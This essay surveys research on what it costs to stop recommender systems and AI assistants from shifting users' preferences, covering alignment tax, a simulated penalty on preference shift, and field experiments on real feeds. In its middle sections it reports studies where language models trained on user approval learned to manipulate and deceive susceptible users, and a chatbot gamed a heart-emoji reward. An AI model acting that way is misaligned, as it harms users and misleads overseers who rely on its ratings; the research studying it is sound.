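# What it costs to stop recommenders and AI assistants from changing what users want

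## How these systems change users, and the ways to limit it

A recommender system is software that chooses what each user of a service sees, such as the next video, the order of posts in a feed, or the products on a shop's front page. An assistant is a conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT, that answers, advises and acts for the person using it. Both adapt to their users, and their users change in response. Someone who joined a video app for cooking clips may want mostly political quarrels a year later, and the app's choices probably contributed to that change. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that the system's behaviour helped to cause.

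Some researchers want to limit such shifts. An influence constraint is any rule, penalty or training choice meant to do that. A constraint can reduce the company's usage, and users may lose good recommendations or a change in themselves that they would have welcomed. The size of these losses depends a good deal on which part of the system the constraint affects.

### How a recommender picks items

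*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) describes the stages of a large recommender, drawing partly on its authors' work at companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. The remaining catalogue can hold billions of items, and a fast, crude filter cuts it to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the user. A ranking model then scores each of these candidates. The highest scorers go on the screen, often after a final step that compares them with one another to avoid showing, for example, ten clips on one subject.

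The score does most of the personalising. In a typical system it is a weighted sum of predictions about what the user will do, along these lines:

score = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · P(share) + w₃ · P(long watch) + other signals

The probabilities come from models fitted to past behaviour. Designers set the weights. The other signals may include the credibility of the source. The sum has no term for what the user will want next month.

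Engagement is the measured use of a product, such as clicks, shares and watch time. Firms rely on it because every session produces data without anyone having to ask a question. Stray and colleagues say this data is many orders of magnitude more plentiful than what surveys and paid raters can deliver. Firms can also use engagement to judge a product change quickly, by giving randomly chosen users different versions in an A/B test and comparing their behaviour. Engagement also affects revenue, since a subscription service depends on keeping its subscribers. But it is only a proxy for how much users value the product. If older people read more slowly, for example, a metric based on reading time will overstate their satisfaction.

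### How an assistant learns from ratings

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers take a pre-trained language model, tune it on examples of ideal answers, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some of these signals are proxies for correctness or safety, and others for whether users like the answer. An update in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before a launch, OpenAI also runs a small A/B test and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. User reactions can therefore influence both how the model is trained and whether OpenAI releases it.

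In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot users would mark with a heart emoji, and used the prediction as a reward. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team chose this signal partly because it tracked retention. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and contented users may simply be more likely both to give hearts and to come back. When the team pushed the reward too hard, the chatbot began collecting hearts by ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

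### Why easier tastes pay

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can score higher either because it gets better at predicting or because its users become easier to predict.

Imagine a news reader who clicks on 50% of the dry reports a feed shows and 40% of the sensational stories. Suppose that each sensational story shown raises the reader's click rate on such stories by ten percentage points, up to 90%, while the rate for dry reports stays the same. The feed shows one story a day for ten days. If it shows only dry reports, the expected total is five clicks. If it shows only sensational stories, the daily chances of a click are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and then 0.9 for the remaining five days, for an expected total of 7.5. Showing only sensational stories therefore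 yields 0.1 fewer expected clicks on the first day but 2.5 more over the ten days. It also changes the reader's taste, so that the reader ends up clicking on 90% of sensational stories instead of 40%.

A myopic system, trained to maximise only the user's next response, would not find that plan. On the first day the dry report is more likely to get a response, so the system shows it, and the same holds on every later day. A long-horizon system, trained to maximise the sum of responses over many future interactions, can find the plan even if no engineer intends the result.

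A myopic system can still change the reader's tastes, though. If the reader instead starts at 55% for sensational stories, and nothing else in the example changes, the myopic system shows one on the first day because it is the better choice that day. The reader's taste for them rises, which makes a sensational story an even better choice the next day. By the fifth day the reader is at 90%, where the long-horizon system would also have led them, even though the myopic system was not trained to cause this change.

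Simulations with richer models of the user give similar results. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users of both long-horizon and myopic recommenders. The long-horizon recommender shifted users' tastes strongly towards one part of the possible range, and the myopic one shifted them less in the same direction. The researchers' conference slides describe that range as running from dry journalism to sensationalized news. According to the researchers, some tastes are more rewarding for the recommender because more content suits them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than lukewarm ones. They designed the simulation so that this incentive would affect the recommender's behavior, and they acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs on real platforms.

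It is also hard to keep a system myopic. Krueger and colleagues trained twenty myopic news recommenders side by side in a toy environment, and every ten steps replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. This had the effect of looking ahead, even though no single recommender did, and user interests drifted faster and further than they did without selection. A firm that trains a myopic system and then keeps whichever version retained the most users in a long A/B test is doing something similar. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the effect by rotating the recommenders among copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from the users it had changed. This worked in their simplest tests but failed in the news environment.

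The nearest evidence for assistants is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), which trained language models on the approval of simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so an average over all users could easily hide the manipulation.

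It is hard to tell from users' behavior whether a system has changed what they want. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a spiral in which people choose content partly because of their existing interests, the content alters those interests, and the altered interests guide the next choice. The spiral does not always escalate. A long run of clicks on one subject could reflect a fixed taste, a taste the feed produced, or a mixture of the two. Similarly, a user's next request to an assistant may be partly a result of its earlier replies.

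Experiments can help distinguish between these explanations. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites one on 689,003 Facebook users, in which altering the stream of posts shifted the emotions people expressed, and another in which leaving Facebook before the 2018 US election reduced people's political polarisation and raised their reported well-being. Both show that a platform can change its users, though neither directly measured what people want.

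### Serving, informing and shaping

A system can serve a preference, inform it or shape it, and people arguing about influence often confuse the three. It serves a preference by giving users something they already want. It informs a preference by changing what users believe, which then changes what they want. It shapes a preference when it changes what users want and no new belief explains the change.

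Philosophers have long distinguished between informing people and shaping what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because they believe fluoride prevents cavities. If they stop believing this, they may drop the preference, but they still want healthy teeth. Someone who tires of one brand of mustard and starts to like another has changed in a different way, because they need not have learned anything new about either brand. A rough test of whether a user was only informed is whether they would have made the new choice immediately if told the facts.

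Suppose a music feed recommends a jazz record to a funk listener. If the listener likes it at first hearing, the feed has found a record that suits a taste they already had. Often, though, the first few records sound shapeless, the feed keeps recommending more, and after two months the listener has learned to enjoy jazz and seeks it out. The feed has then shaped the listener's taste, which no list of facts could have done in an afternoon. Many listeners would be glad of this change.

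A feed that creates a taste for outrage works by the same repeated exposure. It may also inform the user, since some outrageous stories are true, and after a few months it satisfies the new taste very well. An engagement metric may not distinguish it from the jazz feed, because in both cases the user comes back more often and clicks more. But users can feel very differently about the two changes. Philosophers call a preference about one's own preferences second-order, and the encyclopedia's examples include an addict who would prefer not to want to smoke. A person can feel the same way about wanting outrage. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they rely on behavioural signals that carry little information about those desires. Brown also credits recommenders with helping people understand themselves by prompting them to question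 who they are.

Suppose an assistant convinces a user who thought fluoride toothpaste was useless that it works. The user's purchases change, so a measure that compares choices before and after will record a preference shift, even though the user wanted healthy teeth all along. The assistant has only informed the user if it laid out evidence that the user could check and reject. If it used flattery or wore the user down, it did something other than inform, even though the new belief is true.

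Some economists would deny that shaping needs its own category. In a 1977 paper discussed in the encyclopedia, George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that changes in prices and incomes can account for addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing while preferences stay the same. On that view, the jazz listener always wanted musical pleasure and has become better at getting it from jazz. But the outrage reader has then also just become better at getting pleasure from outrage, so a designer can't use this view to tell the two cases apart, which is the distinction a designer most needs. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that belief-based models can represent every change of preference.

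If the jazz case is shaping, then shaping is not always harmful. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues against blocking all such change, because users often consent to it. It proposes that systems learn users' meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about how their own preferences change. Kanwal and Tran track beliefs and preferences separately and propose a rule for each. The rule for preferences limits how far and how fast a system may change them. The rule for beliefs forbids a system from worsening the factual errors on which preferences rest, and it does not apply to moral disagreement.

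### The constraints, from mildest to strictest

Designers and regulators can intervene at several points, here in rough order of strictness.

1. An off switch lets the user turn off personalised ranking, or an assistant's memory. It touches the interface, and the system stays as it was for everyone who leaves the switch alone.
2. A ban on particular features removes devices such as autoplay, endless scrolling or notifications that call the user back. It touches the product around the ranking model and leaves the choice of items as it was.
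3. Ranking by stated satisfaction changes the target that the scores predict, from what users do to what they say about it afterwards. Surveys reach few people, so, as Stray and colleagues explain, firms train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered.
4. A penalty on estimated preference shift touches the training objective: the system loses points for moving users away from a reference course, such as the natural shift, which is how their preferences would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues tried such a penalty in simulation.
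5. Myopic training touches the time horizon of the objective, so that only the next response earns reward. It removes the gain from investing in a changed user, though users may change all the same.
6. A no-personal-data rule touches the inputs, taking away the user's history, profile and stored conversations. The system can then respond only to the present request and to what is popular in general.
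7. A ban on all influence would require users' preferences to develop as if the system had done nothing. It touches every output.

The order is rough because the constraints prevent different problems. Without personal data, a feed cannot target outrage at susceptible readers, but it can still show everybody the most inflammatory story because that story is popular. Ranking by stated satisfaction would penalize the outrage feed if its readers regretted the time they spent there, but not a feed that had changed what they consider time well spent.

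A ban on all influence may be impossible to obey. Kanwal and Tran call preventing influence an implausible goal because any design makes some actions easier than others. Krueger and colleagues add that removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences differs from giving it an incentive to preserve them. An incentive to preserve preferences could reward a system for keeping good arguments and new evidence from its users, so a fluoride sceptic, for example, would remain a sceptic.

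## What counts as a cost, and compared with what

The cost of an influence constraint can only be measured against something else the company could have run. Usually that is the same product without the constraint, but it might be last year's version or no recommender at all. The cost also depends on which outcomes one counts, since a rule that reduces watch time may not affect profits and may leave users better off.

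### The alignment tax

AI researchers call this kind of cost an alignment tax. Wiktionary traces the term to a 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano compared an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants with one that is simply as competent as possible, and called the tax the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

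Two pseudonymous contributors to the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara, define the alignment tax as the extra cost of making sure a system is aligned, relative to building an unaligned alternative. The cost need not be money; they include developers' time, additional computing power and lost performance. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. If the tax is at its maximum, aligning the system destroys all its performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none.

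The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance from the expense of development and from delays before launch. It defines the performance tax precisely. If an unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned model scores a lower number Z′, there is a performance tax on that capability. Expressed as a share of the original score, it is

tax = (Z − Z′) / Z

and it is negative when the aligned model scores higher. The essay prefers to price the tax in computing power. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned rival, each task costs twice as much to run, which is a tax of 100%. This works well for an assistant that solves problems. It works less well for a feed, because extra computation may not win back an evening that the user has decided to spend elsewhere.

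An early attempt to measure the tax gave mixed results. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested language models with and without a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two programming tests, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, apparently because it confused them, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores for models of every size. Changing the test's format affected scores much more than the prompt did.

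Four months later, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that large models trained on human ratings beat plain language models on nearly every capability test. The 2024 essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* cites that work as evidence that the gains from alignment can offset its drawbacks, and adds that all the leading labs have adopted this training because it makes their models more useful.

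One reader objected to the comparison. Raters in that kind of training reward answers for being both helpful and harmless. The reader expected that a model trained on helpfulness alone would be at least as capable, and more useful to people whose requests the ordinary model refuses. The disagreement is partly about the baseline. Human feedback has a negative tax compared with a raw language model, but its harmlessness component could still have a positive tax compared with a model trained only to help. A company considering constraints on its recommender is in the second situation, since it would not otherwise ship a raw, untuned product.

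*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the term in an unrelated sense, for the way training a model on one value shifts its other values.

### Engagement, revenue, capability and welfare

The score Z can stand for at least four things. Engagement is the easiest to measure, and a loss of engagement means people use the product less.

How much revenue a company loses when people use its product less depends on how it makes money. If a constraint reduces viewing by 10%, a video service that sells advertising has about 10% fewer slots to sell. A service with a flat monthly fee earns the same that month, and loses money later only if the drop in viewing leads people to cancel. A company that sells an assistant for a flat fee could even make more profit if subscribers send fewer messages but keep paying, because it pays for the computing power each message uses.

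Capability is what the system is able to do, such as predicting which song a listener will like or answering a medical question correctly. Banning autoplay doesn't reduce capability, because the ranking model remains just as accurate, though people may watch less. A rule against using personal data reduces capability directly, and whether it also reduces engagement depends on how well popular items hold people's attention.

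Losses to users' own welfare are the hardest of these to measure, because measuring them requires knowing what the user would otherwise have done and how that would have turned out. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) gives the example of someone who follows a recommendation to a highly rated restaurant across town, sits in traffic, and wishes they had gone to a café nearby. This would probably look like a success in the platform's data, because the user followed the recommendation.

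### Losses to the company and losses to society

When someone spends an hour less on a feed, its owner loses the advertising revenue for that hour, say 30 cents. This is the company's private loss. The loss to society also includes the effects on the user and everyone else.

Suppose the user sleeps for that hour instead and values the sleep at a dollar more than the scrolling. The company loses 30 cents, so society is 70 cents better off, ignoring advertisers and the people who make the videos. But suppose the user had been learning to repair a bicycle from those videos, and valued that at a dollar more than whatever replaced it. Then the company loses 30 cents and the user loses a dollar, so the constraint costs society $1.30. An engagement metric would record the same lost hour in both cases.

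The user may also open a rival's feed. If the two feeds are equally good or bad for the user, the rival gains the 30 cents that the first company lost, and society as a whole is roughly no better or worse off. A company that restrains itself alone can therefore suffer a large private loss with almost no social cost or benefit. A rule that applies to every feed removes the loss from users switching between feeds, but not the loss from users going to bed.

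We can't tell whether a fall in engagement is a harm or a benefit without knowing what users did with the time instead. Companies mostly report losses in engagement or revenue, which they have reason to care about, but these figures are a poor guide to whether a constraint is worth having.

### A penalty on preference shifts, tested in simulation

Carroll and colleagues ran the penalty on estimated preference shift in a simulation small enough to follow in full. Each user's taste is an arrow pointing in some direction on a circle, and so is each item of content. The engagement from an item is the dot product of the two arrows. Since every arrow has length one, this is the cosine of the angle between them:

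engagement = u · x = cos(angle between taste u and item x)

An item scores 1 if it points the same way as the user's taste, 0 if it is at right angles, and −1 if it points the opposite way.

At each step the recommender shows the user a slate, which is a mix of items, and the user picks one. The choice is partly random. The probability of picking item x is proportional to

(share of x in the slate) × exp(β × engagement from x)

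where β sets how predictable the user is. Suppose half of a slate matches the user's taste perfectly and the other half lies at right angles to it. A user with a β of 1 picks the matching item 2.7 times as often as the other. With a β of 4, the user picks it about 55 times as often.

In the simulation, β depends on the user's taste. It peaks at 1 at 80 degrees and at 4 at 270 degrees. Users whose tastes lie near 270 degrees seldom pick something they only half like, so they give the recommender more engagement. But all the users start around 130 degrees.

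After seeing a slate, users expect future slates to look like its most common items, and their tastes drift towards ones that would make those slates more enjoyable. They still give nine-tenths of the weight to the tastes they already have. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. A recommender can exploit it by showing 270-degree content until users expect it and come to like it. Users who see random slates mostly drift the other way, towards 80 degrees.

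To penalise unwanted shifts, the researchers had to decide which shifts to regard as safe. They used two references:

- **Initial preferences** are the tastes the user started with. Any movement away from them counts against the recommender. Carroll and colleagues call this proposal "very crude", since people's tastes change all the time.
- **Natural shifts** would ideally be the changes in a user who could survey all the content there is and had full control over their own tastes. No such user exists to provide data, so the researchers used the tastes that users develop under random recommendations.

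They measured distance from a reference by rescoring the items that users picked. Suppose a user's taste has moved from 130 to 270 degrees and the user picks an item at 270. The actual engagement score is 1. The same item scores about −0.77 (the cosine of 140 degrees) against the user's initial taste, and about −0.98 against a natural taste of 80 degrees. The penalties are the differences between the actual score and each of these two scores.

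Write E for actual engagement, I for engagement rescored by initial tastes, and N for engagement rescored by natural tastes. The penalised recommender maximises the total over time of

E − ν₁(E − I) − ν₂(E − N)

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the strengths of the penalties. If both are one third, the expression becomes one third of E + I + N, so the recommender simply maximises the sum of the three scores. Carroll and colleagues used this equal weighting. The shifted user's item now earns 1 − 0.77 − 0.98, or −0.75. If the user had stayed at 130 degrees and picked an item there, it would have earned 1 + 1 + 0.64, or 2.64. Moving users to 270 degrees no longer pays.

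The researchers trained a myopic and a long-horizon recommender on engagement alone, and another of each on the penalised objective. These are the average totals over 1,000 simulated runs for each:

| | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement (E) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Rescored by initial tastes (I) | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
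| Rescored by natural tastes (N) | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of 30%. A company already running the unpenalised long-horizon system would face that full loss. A company running the myopic system, which scored 5.71, would lose only about 8% by switching to the penalised long-horizon system, and would get a system that stays far closer to what users originally wanted.

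The penalised myopic recommender scored 6.20, which is 17% less than the unpenalised long-horizon system but 9% more than the unpenalised myopic one. Whether its tax is positive or negative therefore depends on which of those two the company would otherwise have used. I would not base a business case on the negative tax. A myopic system is not designed to maximise total engagement, so a change in its objective can raise the total by accident, and Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour under the penalty as "somewhat arbitrary".

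In practice nobody can observe users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model on 7,500 simulated interaction histories to predict how users behave, and used it in place of the simulated users. Long-horizon recommenders trained against this model, then tested on the simulated users themselves, scored 6.40 for engagement without the penalty and 5.48 with it. This 14% loss was smaller than the 30% loss for the original pair of long-horizon systems, perhaps because the unpenalised system exploited users less effectively when it had learned about them indirectly. When the researchers used the model to evaluate the original pair, it put their engagement at 5.58 and 5.42, a difference of only 3%, so a company that relied on such a model before launch would have greatly underestimated the loss.

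Carroll and colleagues treat the sum in the bottom row as a better proxy for value than engagement alone, and the penalty raised it from 6.33 to 16.05 for the long-horizon system. But the penalised system was trained on this sum, so the increase shows that the training worked and is weak evidence that users are better off. Both references can also be a poor guide to a user's interests. A funk listener who has come to love jazz would score badly by their initial taste, and random music might never have led them to jazz. In 2024 Carroll and other colleagues compared eight objectives for users whose preferences change.

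The percentages are weak evidence about real platforms. The researchers placed the profitable region at 270 degrees, well away from where their users started. On a platform where users' existing tastes are the most profitable, the penalty might cost almost nothing. Each recommender could also choose from only six slates, which limited how well it could satisfy users under the penalty.

The simulation is also limited because its users cannot leave. They must pick something from every slate, so engagement here measures how well the chosen items match their tastes. Companies, however, worry that people will close the app. Field experiments on real feeds, where people can and do close it, are a better guide to the size of the loss.

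### How strict a constraint should be

Uğurel and Yabe prove that, under certain assumptions, users do best when a constraint on recommendations has some intermediate strictness. They study apps that suggest places to go, and they define a user's welfare as the enjoyment of an outing minus the cost of getting there. The constraint is a filter that blocks suggestions that seem unlikely to leave the user better off. If nothing passes, the app makes no suggestion and users choose for themselves.

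Let p be the probability that at least one suggestion passes the filter, μ the average welfare from the suggestions that the app then makes, and U₀ the average welfare when users choose for themselves. Average welfare overall is

U = p·μ + (1 − p)·U₀

A stricter filter removes the least promising suggestions first, which raises μ, but it also leaves the app silent more often, which lowers p. The effect of making the filter slightly stricter is

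U′ = p·μ′ + (μ − U₀)·p′

where the dashes stand for rates of change. The first term is the gain from better suggestions. The second is the loss from silence, and it is negative because p falls. When the filter is very lax, tightening it hardly ever silences the app, so the gain is larger. When the filter is so strict that nothing passes, users are back at U₀ and have lost everything the app could offer them.

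For example, suppose users choosing for themselves get 0.05 on average, and the unfiltered app gives them 0.10. A moderate filter lets the app make suggestions 60% of the time, and those suggestions are worth 0.30, for an overall average of 0.20. A very strict filter lets it make suggestions only 10% of the time. Those suggestions are better, at 0.50, but the overall average is 0.095, slightly worse than with no filter.

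The proof assumes that a stricter filter only removes suggestions and that the remaining uncertainty about users' welfare follows a normal distribution. It also assumes that removing low-scoring suggestions does not make the average worse, which requires the filter's scores to track welfare reasonably well. The most contestable assumption is that the unfiltered app leaves users better off on average than their own choices would. Critics of outrage feeds deny that this is true of those feeds. If even a feed's best suggestions left people worse off than their own choices, the best filter would block everything.

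Uğurel and Yabe also simulated 250 travellers in a grid-shaped city for 60 days. They scored the last day's outings and averaged the results over five runs. The average outing was worth 0.052 without any app and 0.089 with a standard recommender. One of their filters allows a suggestion only if the probability that the outing is worth the trip exceeds a threshold. This filter raised the average to 0.214 with a threshold of 30% and to 0.231 with one of 60%, but from 90% upwards it blocked every suggestion. The theorem predicts a single peak, but the average peaked at both 30% and 60%. The two peaks differ by less than the typical variation between runs, so the second may be noise.

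The other filter blocks suggestions that fall too far short of the best available alternative. It did best at a lenient setting, where the average outing was worth 0.242. That is about halfway between the result for the standard recommender and the 0.377 reached by one with perfect knowledge of users' tastes. With the filter, the share of travellers who ended up worse off than if they had chosen for themselves also fell, from 39.7% to 31.3%.

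These results let us compare the company's loss with the users' gain. The standard recommender made a suggestion on 67% of occasions, and the lenient filter reduced this to 55%. A platform that earned a fixed fee per suggestion would have lost 18% of its income, while the average outing became more than twice as valuable. Under the 60% threshold, the platform would have lost 43%, and users would have done no better than under the lenient filter. Tightening a constraint beyond the best setting for users reduces both the platform's income and the users' gain.

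Finding that setting requires knowing a good deal about users. Uğurel and Yabe reran the simulation with 35 different changes to its settings, one at a time, and both filters still beat the standard recommender in 34 cases. The exception was doubling the system's uncertainty about its users. The filter based on the best alternative then averaged 0.065, below the standard recommender's 0.083, because it blocked many suggestions that would have done people good. The probability filter still did better than both, at 0.228. The simulation covers bad outings but not preference shifts, because the app never changes the travellers' tastes. But it suggests that constraints can interfere with each other, since a rule that takes away a recommender's data about its users could also make it worse at judging when to leave them alone.

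## Engagement lost when feeds are restrained

In most experiments on restraining real feeds, researchers and companies hid certain posts, moved them down the feed or replaced the ranking with something cruder, then measured how much people used the product. These experiments did not restrain preference shift itself.

The results are still useful because a penalty on preference shift would also replace some of the items that the ranking model had scored highest. They show roughly how much usage a company loses when it replaces a few items or all of them, but not what would have happened if it had restrained its feed from the beginning. Years of ranked feeds may have already shaped the tastes of everyone in these experiments, and someone who has learned to like outrage will miss it more than someone who never learned to.

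### Facebook's experiments in 2020

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes the results, citing a summary from the company's internal network. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad". A team trained a model to predict which posts users would rate that way and demoted them in the feed. People then saw less objectionable content, and the team wrote that "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", meaning that people opened Facebook less often.

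The team then demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but neither sessions nor time spent fell, and Facebook adopted this version. A spokesman told the reporters that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. The reporters did not say how much sessions had dropped under the stronger version, so it is unclear how much use Facebook would have lost by keeping it.

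Better figures come from experiments that Meta ran with outside academics around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first for three months. The study's participants were heavier users than average. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average US user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about 21% less time than the ranked group (1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79).

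Some of that time went to competitors. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that people with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok, or 2.19 hours over the whole study, and 20% more on YouTube, or 5.63 hours.

A chronological feed is a poor example of restraint, however. On Facebook it cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, and Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political polarisation or knowledge. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* also notes that Facebook's stock of posts needs some ranking. Without it, people get every post from every group they belong to, and nothing limits the accounts that post all day. The 21% loss therefore comes mostly from giving up ranking altogether.

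Two other experiments in the same project made smaller changes and reduced engagement less. In one, researchers removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Time spent fell by about 5%, from 73% to 64% above the national average, and users did not move to other platforms in significant numbers. In the other, researchers demoted posts from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's politics, so that users saw about a third fewer of these posts for three months. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) notes that this had no effect on time spent.

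Those experiments tested Facebook and Instagram as they were in 2020. Researchers have since tested other platforms and learned to alter feeds without the companies' help.

### Random feeds and hidden posts

The largest loss came from removing ranking completely. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment run with an Indian short-video app that has about 200 million users. The app replaced the ranked feed with randomly chosen posts for 2 million randomly selected users (1%), while a control group of 6 million kept the ranked feed. Over one month, people with the random feed spent 35% less time on the app. They viewed 14% fewer posts, an average of 212 compared with 247 in the control group, so they also spent less time on each post.

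Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations to approximate natural preference shifts, and Kalra's result shows how much engagement an app loses when it actually runs that reference policy. A penalty on preference shift should reduce engagement by less than 35% in the short run, because a random feed also discards what the app knows about each user's existing interests, and a penalised recommender could keep serving those interests.

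The drop in engagement came with no measurable change in political attitudes, and Kalra's follow-up survey was precise enough to rule out differences as small as five percentage points. But with the random feed, the average user saw 27% fewer of the toxic posts Kalra focused on, which attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority. Users who had seen the most of these posts before the experiment saw 49% fewer. They also cut their total viewing by 23% and reported spending more time on other platforms. Users who had previously seen the fewest toxic posts now saw 13 a month instead of 10, since a random feed exposes everyone to the average.

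People shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but they were 18% more likely to share one when they saw it. Kalra concludes that users' tastes are largely fixed and that they seek out what the feed no longer supplies. If so, a penalty on preference shift would cost the company little and barely protect users, because there would be little shift to penalise. A month may be too short to tell, though, because a taste that took two years to form could easily survive four weeks of random videos.

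The app lost little advertising revenue per user. Kalra estimates that the average user saw 2.5 fewer toxic posts for every rupee lost. Toxic posts fell by about five per user on average, which implies a loss of about two rupees per user for the month, or two to three US cents. Across 200 million users, that would be roughly 400 million rupees a month.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic text without changing the ranking. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on a computer. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from a random part of the group, without telling them, and continued for six weeks. It hid anything that a classifier predicted at least 30% of readers would call toxic, which came to 7% of all posts, comments and replies.

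Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%. The number of ads people saw there fell by 27%, so the commercial loss was much larger than the drop in time suggests. Each user saw 2.3 fewer ads a day, worth about 1.5 cents at the 2022 US price of $6.72 per thousand. On Twitter, people saw 6% fewer ads.

The same people spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 related websites that the extension did not filter, a rise of 22%. Most of the extra time went to other social media such as Reddit. The total increase was larger than the time Facebook lost, so people seem to have moved their scrolling elsewhere instead of giving it up. If every platform had hidden the same posts, Facebook would probably have lost less.

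Toxic content seems to attract attention in its own right. Two experiments count against the alternative explanation that any departure from the ranking model's choices lowers engagement. The experiment on like-minded posts changed a large part of the feed without reducing time spent. In a survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues chose the posts themselves and showed them to 4,120 people. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%.

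The design may still have overstated how much engagement a platform would lose. Facebook and Twitter did not adapt to the extension and kept sending treated users posts as toxic as those they sent other users. A company that hid these posts itself could retrain its ranking model and fill the gaps with the most engaging posts that remained.

### Reordering posts, from 2024 on

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that reordered posts on X for a week in the summer before the 2024 US election. A language model checked each political post for eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. One part of the experiment, with 727 participants, moved posts with four or more of these attitudes far down the treatment group's feeds. People in that group saw 91% fewer of these posts than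 the control group. By the end they felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale.

The first version of the paper reported no significant change in time spent, daily sessions, likes or reposts. But according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the version that *Science* published in 2025 found that people with the calmer feed spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged slightly more often with the posts they saw.

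Small losses are hard to detect in a study of this size. Participants spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X, but half of them spent less than 20, so a few heavy users account for much of the total. If one group has a few more of them than the other by chance, a real loss of several percent can disappear or look twice as large. A 3% loss would matter to X, but a one-week study of several hundred people could not reliably detect it.

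A longer test came from Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They used a browser extension to alter Facebook, Reddit and X together, from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants kept their normal feeds or received one of five alternatives:

- One moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
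- One replaced posts on political and social issues with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- One replaced political posts with others that contradicted stereotypes about the two parties.
- One inserted news on subjects the user followed, from 95 credible outlets of varied politics.

Averaged over all five, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Someone who used all three would spend 15 seconds less on them a day. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees.

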